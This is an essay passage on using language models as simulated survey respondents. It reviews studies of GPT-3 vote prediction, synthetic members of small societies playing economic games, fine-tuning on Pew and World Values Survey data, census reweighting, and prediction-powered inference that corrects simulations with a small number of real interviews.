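GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election, so it could not have learned that year's results. But the backstories included each person's party, and it is easy to guess how a strong Republican votes. GPT-3's predictions matched the votes of 97 per cent of strong partisans. Independents are a better test of what the other details add, and in 2020 the model predicted their votes little better than a coin toss would. Argyle and colleagues say that political scientists also find independents especially hard to predict.

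In another test, people judged GPT-3's descriptions of the two parties to be human-written about as often as real ones (61.2 and 61.7 per cent). This shows that the descriptions were plausible, but *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) stresses that plausibility is not evidence that they are valid as survey data.

Later tests were less favourable. Bisbee and others used GPT-3.5 in place of survey participants to rate feelings towards social and political groups. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026), which reuses their data, found that the simulated ratings were biased and varied far less than real ones. Confidence intervals calculated as if the ratings came from people contained the true average in only 3 per cent of cases.

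The results also depend on choices that have nothing to do with public opinion. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that the results were severely sensitive to prompt wording and weak for subgroups. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four such choices: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of personal detail, and how the answer scale is presented. With three options for each, a researcher could produce 81 different silicon samples of the same population and report the one that looks best. Developers also update commercial models, so the same prompt may give different answers a few months later.

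Naming a group gives a model useful information. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, though results varied widely between questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from GPT-5.4 still differed meaningfully from human ones.

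### Synthetic members of small societies

A short label may work especially badly for a society that most writers have never visited. In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja therefore used a long cultural profile instead. For each of six small societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Aché of Paraguay, a program retrieved relevant passages from the web and a model turned them into a profile. GPT-3.5 then played economic games as a representative member of the society.

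In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The synthetic Hadza refused low offers more often than the synthetic Tsimané of Bolivia, as in field studies. However, the agents refused offers much more often than real people did, and real Tsimané and Aché players had refused no offers. Most of the agents, like GPT-3.5 without a profile, also favoured offering 60 per cent, which was more than people usually offer.

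The agent simulating the Yanomami, a people of the Amazon, gave the strangest results. In the dictator game, a player decides how much to give away. González Bonorino and colleagues proposed every gift from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, 100 times each, and the agent agreed to only 4 of the 1,100 proposals. A real player has to choose some division, so these answers do not describe possible behaviour. The researchers speculate that the agent may have rejected the idea of dividing goods with a stranger.

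They report statistically significant differences between societies, but each society had only one agent, which answered each question 100 times. The tests therefore show that the profiles changed the model's answers, not that the answers match how people in these societies differ. The matches with field studies are also weak evidence, because the published results could have been in the model's training text. They also acknowledge that people from WEIRD societies wrote most of the sources for the profiles, so a longer profile may still be an outsider's description.

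### Tuning on survey results

Survey data link answers to the people who gave them, which web pages rarely do. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tuned base models on 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 22 groups of Americans. For each question and group, training lowered the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p_people(a) · log[p_people(a) / p_model(a)],

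summed over the possible answers a. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a question, a model that predicts 70 to 30 has a divergence of 0.02, while one that predicts 99 to 1 has a divergence of 1.18. Training of this kind therefore penalizes a model heavily for giving only the most common answer.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on new topics from Pew and on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. These are the average Wasserstein distances from people's answers, where lower is better:

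| Source of the prediction | Pew, new topics | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best persona prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row shows the sampling noise in the survey itself, which no method can be expected to beat. Tuning closed 40 to 50 per cent of the gap between the best prompt and that limit, but the error was still about three times the noise. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much training data, or about 80,000 questions, would bring a smaller model's distance down to 0.07, which is still more than twice the noise.

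Tuning worked almost as well for groups that were left out as categories in the training data. In a smaller model, it closed 45 per cent of the gap for age groups, which were left out, compared with 47 per cent for the groups that were included. This is a fairly easy test, because Americans over 65 had already contributed to the training data as women, Republicans or graduates.

New countries are a harder test. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, tuned models on 46 countries' answers to 150 questions from the World Values Survey, again using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They tested them on other countries, other questions or both. As a control, they sometimes named the wrong country in the prompt. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match:

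| Version | New African countries, trained questions | Trained countries, new questions | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.650 | 0.585 | 0.613 |
| Tuned, wrong country named | 0.826 | 0.756 | 0.786 |
| Tuned, right country named | 0.881 | 0.777 | 0.823 |
| Tuned, right country, answer options shuffled | 0.820 | 0.753 | 0.782 |

More than four fifths of the average improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country, so most of what the model learned was how people in general answer such questions. Shuffling the answer options reduced the improvement as much as naming the wrong country did, so some of the improvement also depended on the order of the options. The effect of order is small compared with the total improvement, as Cao and colleagues say, but not compared with the part that is specific to a country.

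The tuned models did worse on new questions than on new countries, and they still made countries look more alike than they are. Cao and colleagues advise caution in using even their best models to simulate surveys.

### Weighting by census shares

Poststratification is reweighting applied to survey answers instead of documents. A researcher weights the estimate for each group by the group's share in a census:

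estimate = Σ_g (population share of g) × (estimated answer in g).

Argyle and colleagues get a similar effect by drawing their backstories from a nationally representative survey. As they acknowledge, this works only if the model's answers are right for each backstory. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many adults support a new tax (invented figures):

| Age | Share of adults | Share of writers in the corpus | True support | Model's estimate |
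|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 35% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| 40 to 64 | 40% | 25% | 50% | 55% |
| 65 and over | 25% | 5% | 30% | 20% |

The model's estimates give 71 per cent support when weighted by each age group's share of writers. Census weights lower this to 55 per cent, but the true figure is 48.5. The census weights remove the error caused by having too many young writers. The remaining 6.5 points come from wrong answers within the age groups, and neither better weights nor a million more simulated people would remove them.

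Measured errors within groups can be larger. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) cites a test by G. Elliott Morris and the polling firm Verasight, in which simulated answers about American politics were off by about 8 points for the average subgroup. On disapproval of Donald Trump, the error reached 15 points for some groups, such as Black respondents. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but the result agrees with Shor and colleagues' finding about subgroups.

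A simulation can get the total right and the groups wrong, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. A campaign that used such a simulation to choose which voters to visit could go to the wrong houses even if the simulation had predicted the national vote exactly.

### Adding a few human answers

A researcher who can afford some interviews can use them to measure the model's error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. Let f(X) be the model's answer for a person with characteristics X, and Y that person's real answer. With N simulated people and n real ones, the estimate of the average is

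(1/N) Σ f(X_j) + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f(X_i)).

The first term is the average simulated answer. The second term estimates the model's average error by comparing each real person's answer with the model's answer for that person.

Suppose the model simulates 10,000 adults and 55 per cent of them support the tax. The researcher also interviews 400 people, of whom 48 per cent support it. The model predicted 54 per cent for those 400, so it was 6 points too high. The corrected estimate is 55 − 6 = 49 per cent.

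The interviews alone would have given 48 per cent, so the model is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. When N is much larger than n, as *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) explains, the method gives a narrower confidence interval if

Var(Y − f(X)) < Var(Y).

In other words, the model's errors must vary less from person to person than the answers do. Here Var(Y) is about 0.25, so 400 interviews give a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors have a variance of 0.15, the standard error falls to about 2 points, which would take roughly 650 interviews without the model.

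A model that predicts 48.5 per cent for everybody has the right average but does not reduce the number of interviews needed, because its errors vary exactly as much as the answers do. If a model answers yes or no at random, the variance of the errors doubles, and 400 interviews give only the precision of 200. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's answers by a weight λ, chosen from the data. A useless model gets a weight near zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the interviews.

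With the best weight and a very large number of simulated people, n interviews are worth about n / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the model's answers for them:

| Correlation | What 400 interviews are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.145 | 409 |
| 0.5 | 533 |
| 0.8 | 1,111 |

The simulations built from short personas in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* had a correlation of 0.145, which would save the researcher nine interviews. Richer information, such as the two-hour interviews used in some simulations, may do better, but collecting it also takes people's time. The gain can be large when the persona nearly determines the answer. GPT-3's predictions of votes in 2016 would have made each interview as informative as nearly two, though an ordinary statistical model that used people's party might have done the same.

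*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) found that the kind of facts a census records generally predict health better than they predict political and social attitudes, so the savings are larger on health surveys. It also found that language models were most useful when there were very few human answers to learn from. Conventional models improved as they were trained on more survey data.

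The correction also depends on who is interviewed. If the 400 people are volunteers with unusually strong opinions about tax, the method will shift the model's estimate towards the views of volunteers. The researcher should not also use these interviews to tune the model, because a model that has learned those answers will seem more accurate than it is. The correction applies to the overall average. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population will have about four people among the 400, too few to show how wrong the model is about that group.

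### Populations nobody has surveyed

The correction is impossible where there are no human answers, which is where simulations would be most valuable. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common alternative in which researchers show that a model matches people in a related setting and then use it in place of people in a new one.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* proposes a more careful version, in which a researcher collects earlier questions that have both real and simulated answers and uses the errors on them to judge how far off the simulation may be on a new question. This accounts for the model's bias but assumes that the new question resembles the old ones, which is easier to defend for next year's wave of an American survey than for a first study of the Yanomami.

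One argument for simulating such populations is that the alternative may be a researcher's own guess, which can contain the same stereotypes. Simulations are also cheap, and a mistaken one does little harm if it only helps to plan a study of real people. Argyle and colleagues spent 29 dollars running their study of party descriptions on GPT-3, and they suggest using such runs to try out wordings and choose hypotheses. Suh and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot tests and for deciding which groups to sample more heavily. Their results, and those of Cao and colleagues, also show that tuning can improve a model's predictions for groups and countries absent from the tuning data.

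The main objection to this method is that researchers can check models only on populations that somebody has surveyed. Those populations tend to be richer, better connected and easier to reach than others, so they probably also have more text in the corpus. Average errors for them therefore likely understate the errors for people who have neither surveys nor web pages. Wang and colleagues also object on moral grounds that others have long spoken for disabled people and other marginalized groups, and that replacing their answers with a simulation continues that practice.

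I am convinced by the case for using simulation to plan research, but not by the case for using it to report what a population believes. Even in planning, if a simulation wrongly suggests that everyone in a village agrees about a question, the researcher may drop that question from the study, and nobody will find out that the villagers disagree. In *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), several of the researchers who proposed silicon sampling urge social scientists to stay focused on what they can infer about real people.

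González Bonorino and colleagues propose testing their method by simulating a society where nobody has run these games, recording the predictions, and then running the games with its members. A match would be much better evidence than agreement with published studies, although it would cover only one society and a few games. To test the method on the Yanomami, researchers would first have to get the synthetic player to choose a division.
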